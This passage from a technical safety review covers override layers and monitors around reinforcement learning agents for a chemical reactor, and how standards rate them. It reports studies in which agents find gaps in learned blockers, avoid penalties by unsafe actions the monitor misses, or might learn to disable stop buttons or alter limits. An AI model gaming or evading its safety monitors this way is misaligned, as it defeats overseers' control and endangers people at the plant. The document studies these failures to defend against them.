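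Braband and Schäbe also consider relying on operating experience. They cite a requirement of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 340 and 34,000 years for a single device. Under the 3/p rule, the upper limit of the SIL 4 band does require 300 million hours, but the upper limit of the SIL 1 band requires only 300,000. They conclude that such totals are hard to accumulate and that assessors must examine the model itself.

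Published tests of learned monitors are much smaller. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) trained a monitor to predict whether a reinforcement learning agent would violate a safety limit before the end of a run. They tested it on 1,000 runs each of two standard simulated tasks, in which a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track and a car must climb a hill without crossing the left edge. The monitor predicted all 99 violations by the cart and all 132 by the car. At its most cautious setting, it gave at least 57 time steps of warning and raised 11 false alarms for the cart and 2 for the car.

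By the 3/p rule, these results give an upper bound on the miss probability of about 0.03 for the cart and 0.023 for the car, both in the SIL 1 band for rare demands. To support SIL 2, the monitor would have to predict 300 violations without a miss, and the reactor's easier target would require 15,000. The true miss probability may be much lower than these bounds, but 99 successes are too few to show that.

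The SMARLA monitor also depends on the agent it supervises. To simplify its task, it groups states if the agent assigns them similar expected rewards for each action. If the agent has wrongly learned to rate a dangerous state like a safe one, the monitor may put both in the same group and be unable to tell them apart. Retraining the agent changes these ratings, and therefore the groups on which the monitor was tested.

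*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the monitor on a learned model of the system and its surroundings. The model gives a range for each transition probability, and the monitor uses the values within those ranges that make the observed situation most dangerous. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same sensors. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong, because it has only the sensor readings. Wide ranges also produce more false alarms. An assessor would have to check the ranges against data from the plant, and again when the agent takes the reactor into conditions that the data don't cover.

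## Keeping the rating valid while the agent learns

The agent affects two numbers in the reactor's risk budget, namely how many unsafe actions it proposes in a year and what fraction of them the override layer misses. Training changes both and can move them in opposite directions, so an agent that triggers the layer less often after retraining may be more dangerous than before.

### How training changes the demands

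A blocked command usually lowers the agent's reward, because the layer replaces heating with full cooling and the reactor makes less product, so the agent learns to propose such commands less often. An unsafe command that the layer misses lowers the reward only if an accident follows, so training does little to discourage it. As blocked commands become rarer, missed ones make up a larger share of the agent's remaining unsafe proposals.

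Training can also make the agent more likely to issue unsafe commands that the layer fails to block. This happens if those commands yield more product and seldom cause an accident, or if the simulator contains the same mistake as the layer and never shows the accident.

If an intervention carries little penalty for the agent, the demand rate can rise instead. The agent can run the reactor close to the limit and rely on the layer to cut the heating each time, much as the supervisors at Buncefield used their alarms to control filling.

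An illustrative example shows how these effects change the budget:

| Agent | Blocked per year | Missed per year | Unsafe proposals per year | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 9.998 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.0002 |
| Avoids what the layer blocks | 1.998 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.001 |
| Also uses a gap in the layer | 1.99 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Leans on the layer | 199.96 | 0.04 | 200 | 0.0002 |

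The agent that avoids blocked commands makes four fifths fewer unsafe proposals, but just as many get through as before. An analyst who multiplied the new demand rate by the old miss probability would expect 2 × 0.0002 = 0.0004 misses a year, a fifth of the true figure. The log shows the same drop in unsafe proposals for the agent that also uses a gap, but its misses are five times as frequent as before. The agent that relies on the layer makes more unsafe proposals. If the extra ones get through at the same rate as the old ones, as assumed in the table, the miss probability is unchanged, but the misses come to twenty times the reactor's whole budget of 0.002 a year.

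### A safer controller in a less safe car

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) measured the first of these effects in a driving simulator. A neural network learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and a separate monitor braked when the car came too close to an obstacle. The monitor used a laser scanner, which the network did not use. It contained no machine learning and stayed the same throughout.

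The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The replay reproduced the same events, so if a crash no longer happened, the monitor had prevented it.

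The results with the lightest traffic were:

| Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes the monitor failed to prevent | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 24% | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 24% | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 31% | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 28% | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 43% | 0.125 |

C5 was by far the safest driver on its own, but it was no safer than C2 when both had the monitor. With twice as many vehicles on the road, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor and 18% more often with it. Averaged over all traffic levels, the rate with the monitor was 0.174 crashes per km for C5 and 0.154 for C2. Combining C5's own crash rate with the monitor's performance on C2 would have predicted 0.107 for C5 with the monitor, an underestimate of 39%.

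The monitor's share of failures rose from C2 to C5 at all four traffic levels, so the rise is probably not due to chance. The 18% difference is less certain, because each version could crash at most 600 times at each traffic level. The cars were also far from roadworthy, and the study followed only one training run. Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. They conclude that developers need to reassess the controller and the monitor together whenever the controller changes.

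Choosing between trained versions can have the same effect as training. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers who choose a version by how often a monitor triggers might accidentally pick one that hides its bad behaviour better, though this effect is likely to be minor in practice. It would have mattered in the driving experiment, where the monitor made the fewest successful interventions per kilometre with C5, so a developer choosing by that measure would have picked C5 over C2.

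### Agents that find the gaps

*Trial without Error* (William Saunders, Girish Sastry and colleagues, 2017) examines a learned override layer. A person watched an agent play Atari games for about four hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking while the agent continued training.

This worked for simple catastrophes. The network prevented every catastrophe in Pong, where the agent had to keep its paddle out of a zone at the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, where it was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, the agent was not allowed to lose a life on the first level, although it could gain points by dying and replaying the level. The network cut deaths there about fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent found situations in which the network failed to block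 it.

The Road Runner result matters most for a safety rating because the forbidden action earned reward. Any test of the blocking network on the agent's early play would have underestimated the network's miss probability in later play. The researchers also concluded that the method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments. The network learns from examples of catastrophic actions, and the rarer these are, the longer someone has to watch for them.

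One remedy is to add every miss to the override layer's rules. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) does this with a table. Whenever an agent takes a catastrophic action, the program stores the action and the state, and no agent that uses the table can repeat that combination. Each catastrophe still has to happen once before the table can block it. An exact table also fails where states vary continuously, since the reactor will almost never return to exactly the same temperature, pressure and flow. A learned classifier could generalise to similar states, but Shperberg and colleagues note that it may let the agent repeat a recorded mistake.

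They also assume that someone can identify which action caused the catastrophe. In the reactor, the command that causes a runaway may come many minutes before it. Engineers can still learn from near misses in this way, for example by lowering the heating limit at low coolant flow. After each such change, they have to restart the layer's failure-free test.

### Agents that lean on the override layer

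*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) examines whether agents come to depend on an override layer. The researchers trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They varied the type of layer, the learning algorithm and how the agents learned about interventions, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. They then tested the trained agents with the layer on and off.

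One set of results comes from a two-dimensional docking task, with a layer that switches to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe region. All the agents used the learning algorithm PPO, and this table shows results from tests with the layer on.

| How the agents trained | Steps with an intervention, per run | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 269 | 60% |
| Without the layer, with a penalty for breaking safety limits | 1.0 | 0.1% |
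| With the layer | 242 | 69% |
| With the layer and a penalty for interventions | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| With the layer, learning from the corrected actions | 371 | Practically all |

A small penalty cut the demands on the layer more than two hundredfold, and the agents trained with the layer docked about as often with the penalty as without it. Among the agents that received no penalty and learned from their own commands, those trained without the layer triggered it on 269 steps per run, slightly more than the 242 for those trained with it. Most of the demands from these two groups therefore came from the lack of a penalty rather than from a habit of relying on the layer.

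Agents did come to depend on a different type of layer, which simulates the backup controller before deciding whether to intervene. Agents trained with this layer but without a penalty docked in 92% of runs when it was on and 34% when it was off. With the penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, penalised agents did equally well with the layer on or off. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence also varied with the random seed. Two agents trained by the same method can place very different demands on the layer, so engineers have to measure the demand rate for each trained agent.

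*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows how heavily an agent can depend on a layer that overrides its actions. The paper trains agents to choose both a control action and the time until the next one. With the time fixed and the agent choosing only the action, the override fired on 80.6% of steps in the pendulum task, and a conventional controller was in effect controlling the pendulum. Removing the override and its penalty from training made the agents worse on all three test systems. A layer can therefore improve training even if the agent later depends on it.

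The size of the penalty matters, as Thumm and colleagues found with their navigation robot. The penalty applies only to unsafe actions that the layer recognises, so an agent can avoid it either by acting safely or by acting unsafely in ways the layer misses. Both lower the demand rate, and an engineer cannot tell from the log which has happened. These experiments were not designed to measure this drawback of penalising interventions.

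Training agents without the layer and penalising them when they actually break a safety limit may avoid this problem. The agents in the second row of the table were trained this way, and they triggered the layer about as rarely as the agents penalised for interventions. For the reactor, engineers could train the agent in a simulator without the override layer and penalise it when the true temperature exceeds 180 °C. The agent would then gain nothing from unsafe commands that the layer fails to block. This protects against gaps in the layer where the simulator is correct, but not against mistakes that the layer and the simulator share.

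### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) addresses a related problem. An operator sometimes has to stop a robot or take over from it. If these interruptions reduce the robot's reward, it may learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning rules that do not have this effect, and two standard rules differ in this respect.

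Both rules estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, b), where b ranges over all actions available in the next state
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

Suppose the agent can hold the reactor at 150 °C, which is worth 8, or at 165 °C, which is worth 10 if uninterrupted and 2 if interrupted. If interruptions occur half the time at 165 °C, Sarsa values that choice at about 6 and the agent moves to 150 °C. Q-learning uses the best available action regardless of what happened, so it still values 165 °C at 10 and the agent keeps aiming for it.

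Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning that under certain conditions it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted. Ordinary Sarsa is not, but they gave a modified version that is. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt found similar differences among common algorithms in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). Some algorithms ignore changes to their actions, while others try to varying degrees to avoid changes that reduce reward.

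An agent that ignores interruptions as it learns only partly suits an override layer. A Q-learning agent has no learned incentive to evade or disable the layer, but it also has no incentive to stop proposing actions the layer blocks. A Sarsa agent learns to place fewer demands on the layer by proposing fewer of these actions, but it may also reduce demands in any other way its actions allow.

The proof has conditions that a plant is unlikely to meet. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and interruptions must leave it enough opportunity to do so. An override layer blocks every unsafe command it recognises, so the agent never observes what those commands would have done. The Q-learning result also assumes a table of values and unlimited experience, whereas practical agents use neural networks and finite training.

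The result can also fail to hold because of how the software records an intervention. If it stores the agent's original command with the outcome of the replacement command, Q-learning treats the layer as part of the reactor and learns that full heat near the limit leads to safe cooling. Neither rule protects against unsafe commands that the layer misses, because no interruption occurs and the agent learns from the reward as usual.

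### Freezing the agent or limiting its updates

The simplest way to keep the demand profile stable is to freeze the agent before it enters service. The plant then runs the policy that was tested. Engineers can collect data during operation, retrain a copy elsewhere and install it only after it passes a new assessment.

The plant can still change after freezing, however. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when equipment changes while the shield stays fixed. An agent steered a simulated vehicle past ten obstacles to a target. The shield kept the distance to each obstacle greater than the braking distance, which is proportional to the vehicle's mass and inversely proportional to its braking force. The researchers trained five agents, then varied the mass and the maximum forces,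 running each agent 100 times per setting.

Collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle had become heavier or its brakes weaker and the shield still used the old values. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions, even though the agent had not changed. The simulator supplied the exact new values, but a plant would have to measure them. In the reactor, a shield tied to the plant's maintenance records could lower the heating limit when an inspection finds that fouling has lengthened the cooling delay.

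The experiment also bears on how much a company loses by freezing its agent. After the change, Stolz and colleagues either trained the agents for 200,000 more steps or retrained them from scratch for 2 million. Both methods helped when the vehicle could accelerate harder, but in many other settings the benefit was minor. The researchers attribute this partly to the task's simplicity and expect larger effects in complex systems.

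A compromise is to let the agent keep learning within limits. Suppose the new policy may give each command, in every state, at most 1.01 times its probability under the tested policy. The probability of any sequence of n commands and outcomes can then grow by a factor of at most 1.01ⁿ. The reactor's agent issues 360 commands an hour, and 1.01³⁶⁰ is about 36. A missed unsafe command within the next hour is therefore at most 36 times as likely as under the tested policy, starting from the same state.

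This guarantee covers the demand rate and the miss probability together, but it weakens quickly over time. With a limit of 1.001, the factor is 1.4 for an hour but more than 5,000 for a day. Engineers must also compare each update with the policy they tested, not just with the previous update, because many small permitted changes can add up to an entirely different policy. A limit on the states the agent may enter, such as ranges for temperature and flow, is usually easier to check and does not weaken over time.

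### Logging demands and suspending operation

Plant operators can check whether the demand rate assumed in the safety requirements still holds by logging the override layer's interventions and comparing their rate with the assumed one. IEC 61511 already calls for this comparison for conventional safety functions. For the reactor, each log entry should record the time, the proposed command, the readings, the replacement action, how the temperature then changed and the agent's version.

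The plant also needs a threshold for suspending the agent and returning control to the conventional controller. Suppose engineers expect ten unsafe proposals a year, based on simulation, and the safety requirements allow at most 100. If the plant suspends the agent whenever the layer blocks five commands in a calendar month, an agent that behaves as expected will be suspended unnecessarily about once in 50 years. If the rate has risen to 100 a year, there is a 92% chance that the agent will be suspended in the first month.

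These probabilities assume independent events, so engineers should group blocked commands that share a cause when they estimate the rate. They also have to separate needless blocks from justified ones, or a layer that often blocks safe commands will keep suspending a harmless agent.

A low count of logged demands is weaker evidence than a high one. In the illustrative table at the start, retraining cuts logged demands from ten a year to two while misses become five times as frequent. Stolz and colleagues found settings in which the shield intervened more often although the agent performed as well or better. The threshold can flag a change in behaviour, but the intervention rate alone does not measure safety. If the rate falls sharply after retraining, engineers should also look for misses, such as temperature peaks with no blocked command before them.

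Other monitors can detect changes that the intervention log does not record. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes one that compares inputs and outputs in operation with those from training and raises an alert when the difference exceeds a threshold. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends recording violated requirements, situations missing from the training data and other anomalies. It also calls for monitors on individual components as well as on the whole system, because some component errors do not affect the final decision.

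An alert should also lead to a review of the safety argument. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) mentions both responding immediately, such as with a fallback system or restricted operation, and considering the effect on the safety case. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose restricting or suspending a system that has drifted, but issuing a new certification if its surroundings have gradually changed, because the old one no longer describes the conditions of use. Their paper is a company's draft without experiments, but the distinction is useful. For example, a reactor that receives a new raw material needs a new analysis even if its agent has behaved perfectly.

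### Controlling bypasses

Technicians sometimes have to bypass a protection layer to test or repair it. If a conventional controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, an eight-hour bypass once a year adds about 0.00009 unprotected failures a year. If an agent makes ten unsafe proposals a year, the same bypass lets through about 0.009 of them a year, more than four times the reactor's whole budget. At one unsafe proposal a day, it lets through about 0.33 a year.

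The plant should therefore never run the agent while the override layer is bypassed. An interlock can enforce this by switching control to the conventional controller as soon as someone bypasses the layer. This matters even more for an agent that depends on the layer, like the docking agents that succeeded far less often without it.

The usual precautions for a bypass still apply. Someone outside the operating shift should authorise it, the control room should display it continuously, and it should end automatically after a set time. The log should count each hour of bypass, because the hardware calculation assumes that the layer is unavailable only when it has failed. Frequent bypass requests may mean that the layer blocks too many safe commands.

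### Protection against tampering

Failure rates do not cover deliberate attacks. In 2017, attackers entered the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the controllers of its safety system. They tried to change the controllers' programs with malware that investigators later named Triton. The controllers had a key switch that could prevent program changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the intrusion. The security company FireEye disclosed the attack that December.

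The attack caused no explosion or release, but it showed that a safety system can be a target. An attacker who disables the shutdown and then disturbs the process defeats two protection layers with one intrusion. This is a common cause failure with no known rate, and a SIL calculation that treats the layers as independent leaves it out.

Developers of a learning agent need to collect data and install new versions, which can add new routes into the plant. The override layer should therefore have a separate network, and its log should leave through a connection that physically cannot carry data back. A key switch should block changes to the layer's program and limits except during authorised work. Engineers can also regularly compare the installed program with a protected copy.

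The same separation applies to the agent and the people who train it. The agent should be able to command only the heater and valve. If one of its outputs could change the 166.5 °C limit, it might learn during training that doing so raises the reward. Eide and Holt recommend keeping append-only logs separate from the limits currently in force. Engineers can then revise a limit after a new assessment without changing the record of what happened under the old one.

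### Reassessing the agent after retraining

A plant that follows the safety life cycle carries out an *impact analysis* before it changes anything that could affect a safety function. Engineers list what the change touches, decide which earlier phases they have to repeat, and record the result. A new version of the agent needs such an analysis even if nobody has altered the override layer. (Whether the law also treats it as a new product is a separate matter.)

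The analysis can begin with the claims behind the rating. The following list applies when only the agent has changed.

| Claim | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hardware failure rates | Stand if the layer has its own valve; a shared valve may move more often |
| Credit for self-tests | Check against the new demand rate |
| The program blocks heating above 166.5 °C | Stands |
| This rule keeps the temperature at or below 180 °C | Stands while the heating rate, cooling delay and thermometer error stay within their limits |
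| The layer probably has no faults | Stands if the assessor considered everything the agent could do |
| Rate of unsafe proposals | Make again |
| Measured miss probability | Make again |
| List of hazards | Review for new ways of running the plant |

When the agent changes, claims about the override layer itself and the reactor's physical limits still hold, but engineers must re-establish claims about the agent or about the layer's performance on the agent's proposals. Many common measures of a monitor are claims about this kind of performance. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines measures of the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost by using it. All three depend on the errors of the component it supervises, so retraining that component can change them even if the monitor stays the same.

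The claim that the layer has no faults may not hold for a new agent if an assessor examined the rule only for the conditions the old agent produced. The new agent may create other conditions that expose a fault.

Engineers can check the new miss rate by repeating the failure-free test of 1,500 simulated years, which takes one computer 55 days. A company that retrains its agent every three months can easily finish the test before the next retraining. Testing daily updates would need 55 computers running constantly, and an agent that updates itself after every command would change long before its test was finished.

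The people who train the agent should not run this test. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), an independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, who use their own test plan. Otherwise developers could choose the version that happens to pass. Eide and Holt add that every confirmed failure should become a mandatory case in later tests. Both rules can be followed if the known failures form a published part of the test and the independent team adds hidden cases.

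### A frozen agent or continued learning

Continued learning may be useful because plants change as catalysts age, heat exchangers foul and raw materials vary. A frozen agent may propose more unsafe actions as its training becomes out of date. An agent that adapts could avoid this and increase production. It could also learn from rare situations that no simulator contained.

For a reactor that relies on a measured miss probability, freezing the agent between assessments is better than letting it learn continuously, because every update changes the demand profile that probability depends on. An agent that learns on the plant also has to explore there. If the plant changes over months, as it does with fouling, periodic retraining keeps most of the benefit of continuous learning. The company can test each version before use and go back to the previous one if the new one triggers too many interventions.

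Continued learning is easier to defend if the claim doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. Engineers can use the 166.5 °C rule to supervise a changing agent if they are confident that it holds for every command and keep checking the cooling delay. An independent shutdown that can handle everything the layer misses makes the claim depend even less on the agent. Even then, someone has to watch for hazards that no temperature limit covers, such as rapid temperature swings that could crack the vessel.

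## What standards and certifiers accept

Before a company runs a learning agent behind an override layer, it usually has to convince an independent assessor that the arrangement is safe. The outcome depends mainly on whether the override layer has also learned. If engineers built the layer by conventional methods, the assessor can rate it under existing standards. If the layer learned to recognise unsafe actions, the assessor has hardly any established way to rate it, unless engineers can read and check what it has learned.

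### One row in IEC 61508

Engineers often cite IEC 61508 as ruling out AI above SIL 1. The claim comes from one row in part 3, the software part, which grades software architecture techniques by SIL. Erskine and Milburn (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, report that AI is "positively not recommended" above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, gives the same grades. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, goes further, saying the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI.

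The row is narrower than these readings suggest. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and the rows around it cover other ways for safety software to cope with faults: retrying a failed operation, continuing with reduced functions, and reconfiguring a program while it runs. The row therefore concerns AI inside the safety system, whereas the reactor's agent is outside it, like any ordinary controller. Lundteigen also explains that a team may still use a "not recommended" technique if it can justify doing so.

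The narrow reading helps a learned override layer very little, because IEC 61508 also lists properties that safety software should have. Lundteigen picks out four that are difficult to achieve with AI:

- *A correct specification*: the training data specify a learned program only implicitly, so its requirements are vaguer.
- *Freedom from design faults*: reviewers can't inspect the program in the way they inspect ordinary code.
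- *Simplicity*: engineers must understand a safety function well enough to verify it fully.
- *Predictable behaviour*: a program trained on incomplete data may do something unexpected.

The reactor's 166.5 °C rule has all four properties if its assumptions about the plant are right. Each of them would be hard to achieve with a network trained on ten thousand records of past temperatures, even if the standard had no row on AI.

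The committee is reviewing that row and the one on reconfiguration, which could apply to a robot that adjusts its network while it works. The third edition isn't due until early 2027, so assessors still use the 2010 text. The railway software standard has a similar table. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment will clarify that the table is meant mainly for safety-related functions and give examples of AI in areas that are not critical to safety.

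### How an assessor reviews a conventional layer

IEC 61511 requires an independent assessment before a safety system starts up and again at regular intervals, for example every five years. According to Lundteigen, one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site interviewing staff and checking a selection of documents. They ask, for instance, whether safety functions are separate from ordinary control functions, whether redundant channels avoid common causes of failure, and whether technicians can test every function.

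An engineer can answer these questions for the reactor's override layer without mentioning the agent. None of the ten design questions in Lundteigen's sample checklist is about what produces the demands. This makes a conventional layer around a learning agent easy to rate, but the assessor can easily rely on wrong assumptions. In a review this short, the assessor is unlikely to discover that the demand rate depends on the agent's training unless this is written in the safety requirements. If the company retrains the agent every three months, twenty versions will have run between two five-yearly assessments. The requirements should therefore include the highest permitted rate of unsafe proposals and list which changes to the agent require a new assessment.

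Certified equipment can shorten the review. For example, the German testing company TÜV SÜD has certified a safety controller made by ABB, and ABB's safety manual lists the programming methods allowed at each SIL. Up to SIL 3, engineers may draw the logic as connected blocks or write it as program text without loops.

The 166.5 °C rule fits these restrictions because it needs only a comparison and a timer. A control barrier function is harder to fit because the layer has to solve an optimisation problem, usually by repeating a calculation until the answer is accurate enough. A program that predicts the reactor's temperature minute by minute would normally use a loop too. Engineers would have to rewrite these programs or get separate approval for them, even though neither contains any machine learning. The complexity of a conventional override layer is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle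 to its certification than the agent it overrides.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, covers AI and functional safety. India has adopted the same text as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The reactor's agent and override layer are an example of the second use.

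A technical report gives guidance and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify that a product complies with it. Ladkin (2024) points out that courts and other organisations may still treat it as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

TR 5469 gives an example classification with six usage levels, based on how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. The reactor examples in this table are illustrative.

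| Usage level | Role of the AI | Reactor example | May it learn in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions | A network decides when to block heating | No |
| A2 | In the safety system, but it can't make decisions | A network warns that a thermometer is drifting | No |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions | A learning program proposes the heating limit | No |
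| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't make decisions | A learning program helps to design a display of thermometer faults | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The agent changes how often the layer has to act | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An agent whose behaviour can't weaken the layer | Yes |

The classification also has three technology classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. A component can contain parts from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

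At levels A1 to C, existing standards are enough for class I, class II needs an additional set of requirements, and there is no accepted route for class III. At level D, engineers can apply the existing approach to risk reduction for all three classes.

### The level of the reactor's agent

TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The reactor's agent does this, so at first sight it belongs at level C. It would then have to stay frozen in service, and if its network were class III, there would be no accepted way to use it. These rules are stricter than those for an ordinary controller, which can also change the demand rate but needs no safety rating unless someone claims that it has fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour.

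The strictness makes sense if the layer's rating depends on a measured miss probability, because training can make that figure wrong, but less so if the rating holds for any command the agent could send. Suppose the engineer calculates the hardware requirement for constant demand, gives the layer its own thermometer and valve, and proves that the 166.5 °C rule works for every command. The demand rate then no longer affects the calculation, and the company can argue that the agent is at level D, where it may keep learning.

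An assessor might disagree. TR 5469 requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" for level D, and its example is software isolation, such as a sandbox. A sandbox stops the agent from tampering with the override program, but not from sending unsafe commands more often. TR 5469 also discusses adding a separate safety system for critical controls, but it mentions levels C and D together without specifying which one applies. A company that wants the agent to keep learning should therefore settle this with its assessor before designing the plant.

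### Rating a learned override layer

A network that decides when to block heating is at level A1, so an assessor can consider it only if it is class I or II. Under TR 5469, learned knowledge can reach class I if engineers analyse and verify what the program has learned, or extract it and write it as ordinary software. For example, a learning program might find from plant records that heating should stop at 160.5 °C when coolant flow is low and at 166.5 °C otherwise. If engineers can confirm both limits from the physics of the reactor, they can program them as two comparisons. The assessor then reviews those comparisons, regardless of how the limits were found.

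Large networks rarely allow this. For class II, TR 5469 suggests looking separately at how developers collect the data, how the program learns from them and how it produces its output. At each stage, engineers decide which properties are needed, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for accepting the result. They must then show, in an overall argument, that these criteria fit the usual limits on risk. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but meeting the criteria doesn't establish a failure probability.

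An annex considers how each software method in IEC 61508 applies to AI. Several become much weaker. A coding standard works for the libraries but is very difficult to apply to the network itself. Engineers can also measure how many of a program's statements their tests have run, but a deep network typically has no branching statements, so a test with a single temperature reading may run nearly all of them without showing how the network behaves at any other reading. Formal proof is possible for parts of an AI system but hardly for the whole.

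Statistical testing fares better, as long as the test data resemble the data in use. TR 5469 recommends including more rare events with serious consequences, so that their share of the test reflects their risk instead of their frequency. This helps find faults, but engineers have to correct for it when estimating the miss probability. The layer in the earlier example misses unsafe proposals only at low coolant flow, so a test with half of its cases at low flow would give a miss probability of 0.002 instead of the true 0.0002. Weighting the low-flow result by its real share of 5% removes the error.

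Another suggested remedy is redundancy, in which different teams train several networks on different data and engineers then run simulations to demonstrate that the networks have no common cause failures. Butler and Finelli showed that, for conventional programs, a test without joint failures doesn't establish independence, and the same limit applies to these simulations.

Experience in service is no easier to use. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by exida that failure rates based on field experience should rest on 30 million operating hours in at least ten different applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours. The suggestion is for hardware, and a learned layer would have even more difficulty meeting it because upgrades can invalidate earlier experience. If developers retrained the layer every year, they would need more than 3,400 copies in service to collect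 30 million hours before the next version.

Britain leaves more room for safety arguments that don't rely on a standard. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) explains that companies must demonstrate safety to British regulators, normally by following standards, but can argue from first principles where no standard exists. The IET, a professional body for engineers, considers such arguments necessary for AI because AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards. It also warns that there are no generally agreed norms of good practice, and that following its own guidance may not be enough to comply with the law. A company could therefore get a learned layer accepted in principle, but it would have to persuade the regulator without the support of a standard.

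### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 does not fit systems in which AI controls equipment. The text he quotes divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model and produces something like a prediction. He compares the model to an oracle. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so engineers can often assess it under IEC 61508.

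Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a neural network helps to steer a vehicle and may keep learning while it does so. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with such a system, partly to let the pilot fly normally even after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces. A controller like this sends commands to the equipment instead of answering queries. It embodies the knowledge about the task, contains the neural network, and can cause harm by sending a wrong command. Ladkin therefore sees no part of it that corresponds to the harmless algorithm, and he concludes that TR 5469 does not address the safety of adaptive controllers.

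The published wording addresses part of this criticism. It divides an AI system into a model and its parameters, which hold the knowledge. In a neural network, the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the model is the program that calculates with them. This division fits a learned controller well, because engineers can check the program by conventional methods, though the parameters remain difficult to check.

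Ladkin's point about feedback is harder to answer. A controller's commands change the state of the equipment, which affects what the controller observes next. TR 5469 notes that its diagram of an AI system omits these loops. This omission is serious for a reinforcement learning agent because the loop determines which situations the override layer has to handle. An assessor who checks the training data, the learning and the output one after another could miss an agent that steers the reactor into the states where the layer is weakest.

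Ladkin also says that any safety function must sit between the adaptive controller and the equipment, as the override layer does. He supposes that it would use the same model of the surroundings as the controller. That would be a poor choice for the reactor, because an error in the shared model could cause errors in both the agent and the layer.

### Newer standards and methods

ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to succeed TR 5469. A committee vote on a draft of part 3 closed in April 2026. Unlike TR 5469, a technical specification can contain requirements, so an assessor could check a product against it.

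Of the approaches taken in other industries, the aircraft standard ASTM F3269 is the closest to an override layer. It allows a complex function that engineers can't fully verify, as long as the function runs in a Simplex arrangement with a trusted monitor and backup.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Because cars need learned perception, it has to address evidence about the AI itself, including its data, training and behaviour in use. AMLAS-RL, the York method by Imrie and colleagues, does something similar for reinforcement learning. It adapts an existing method for other kinds of machine learning and produces a structured safety argument. Its developers illustrate this with a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding.

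The aircraft approach fits the reactor better because a simple monitor can measure the danger directly. AMLAS-RL could still help the company show that its agent makes few unsafe proposals. That would support the demand rate in the risk budget, but it wouldn't replace the evidence for the layer.

### European law

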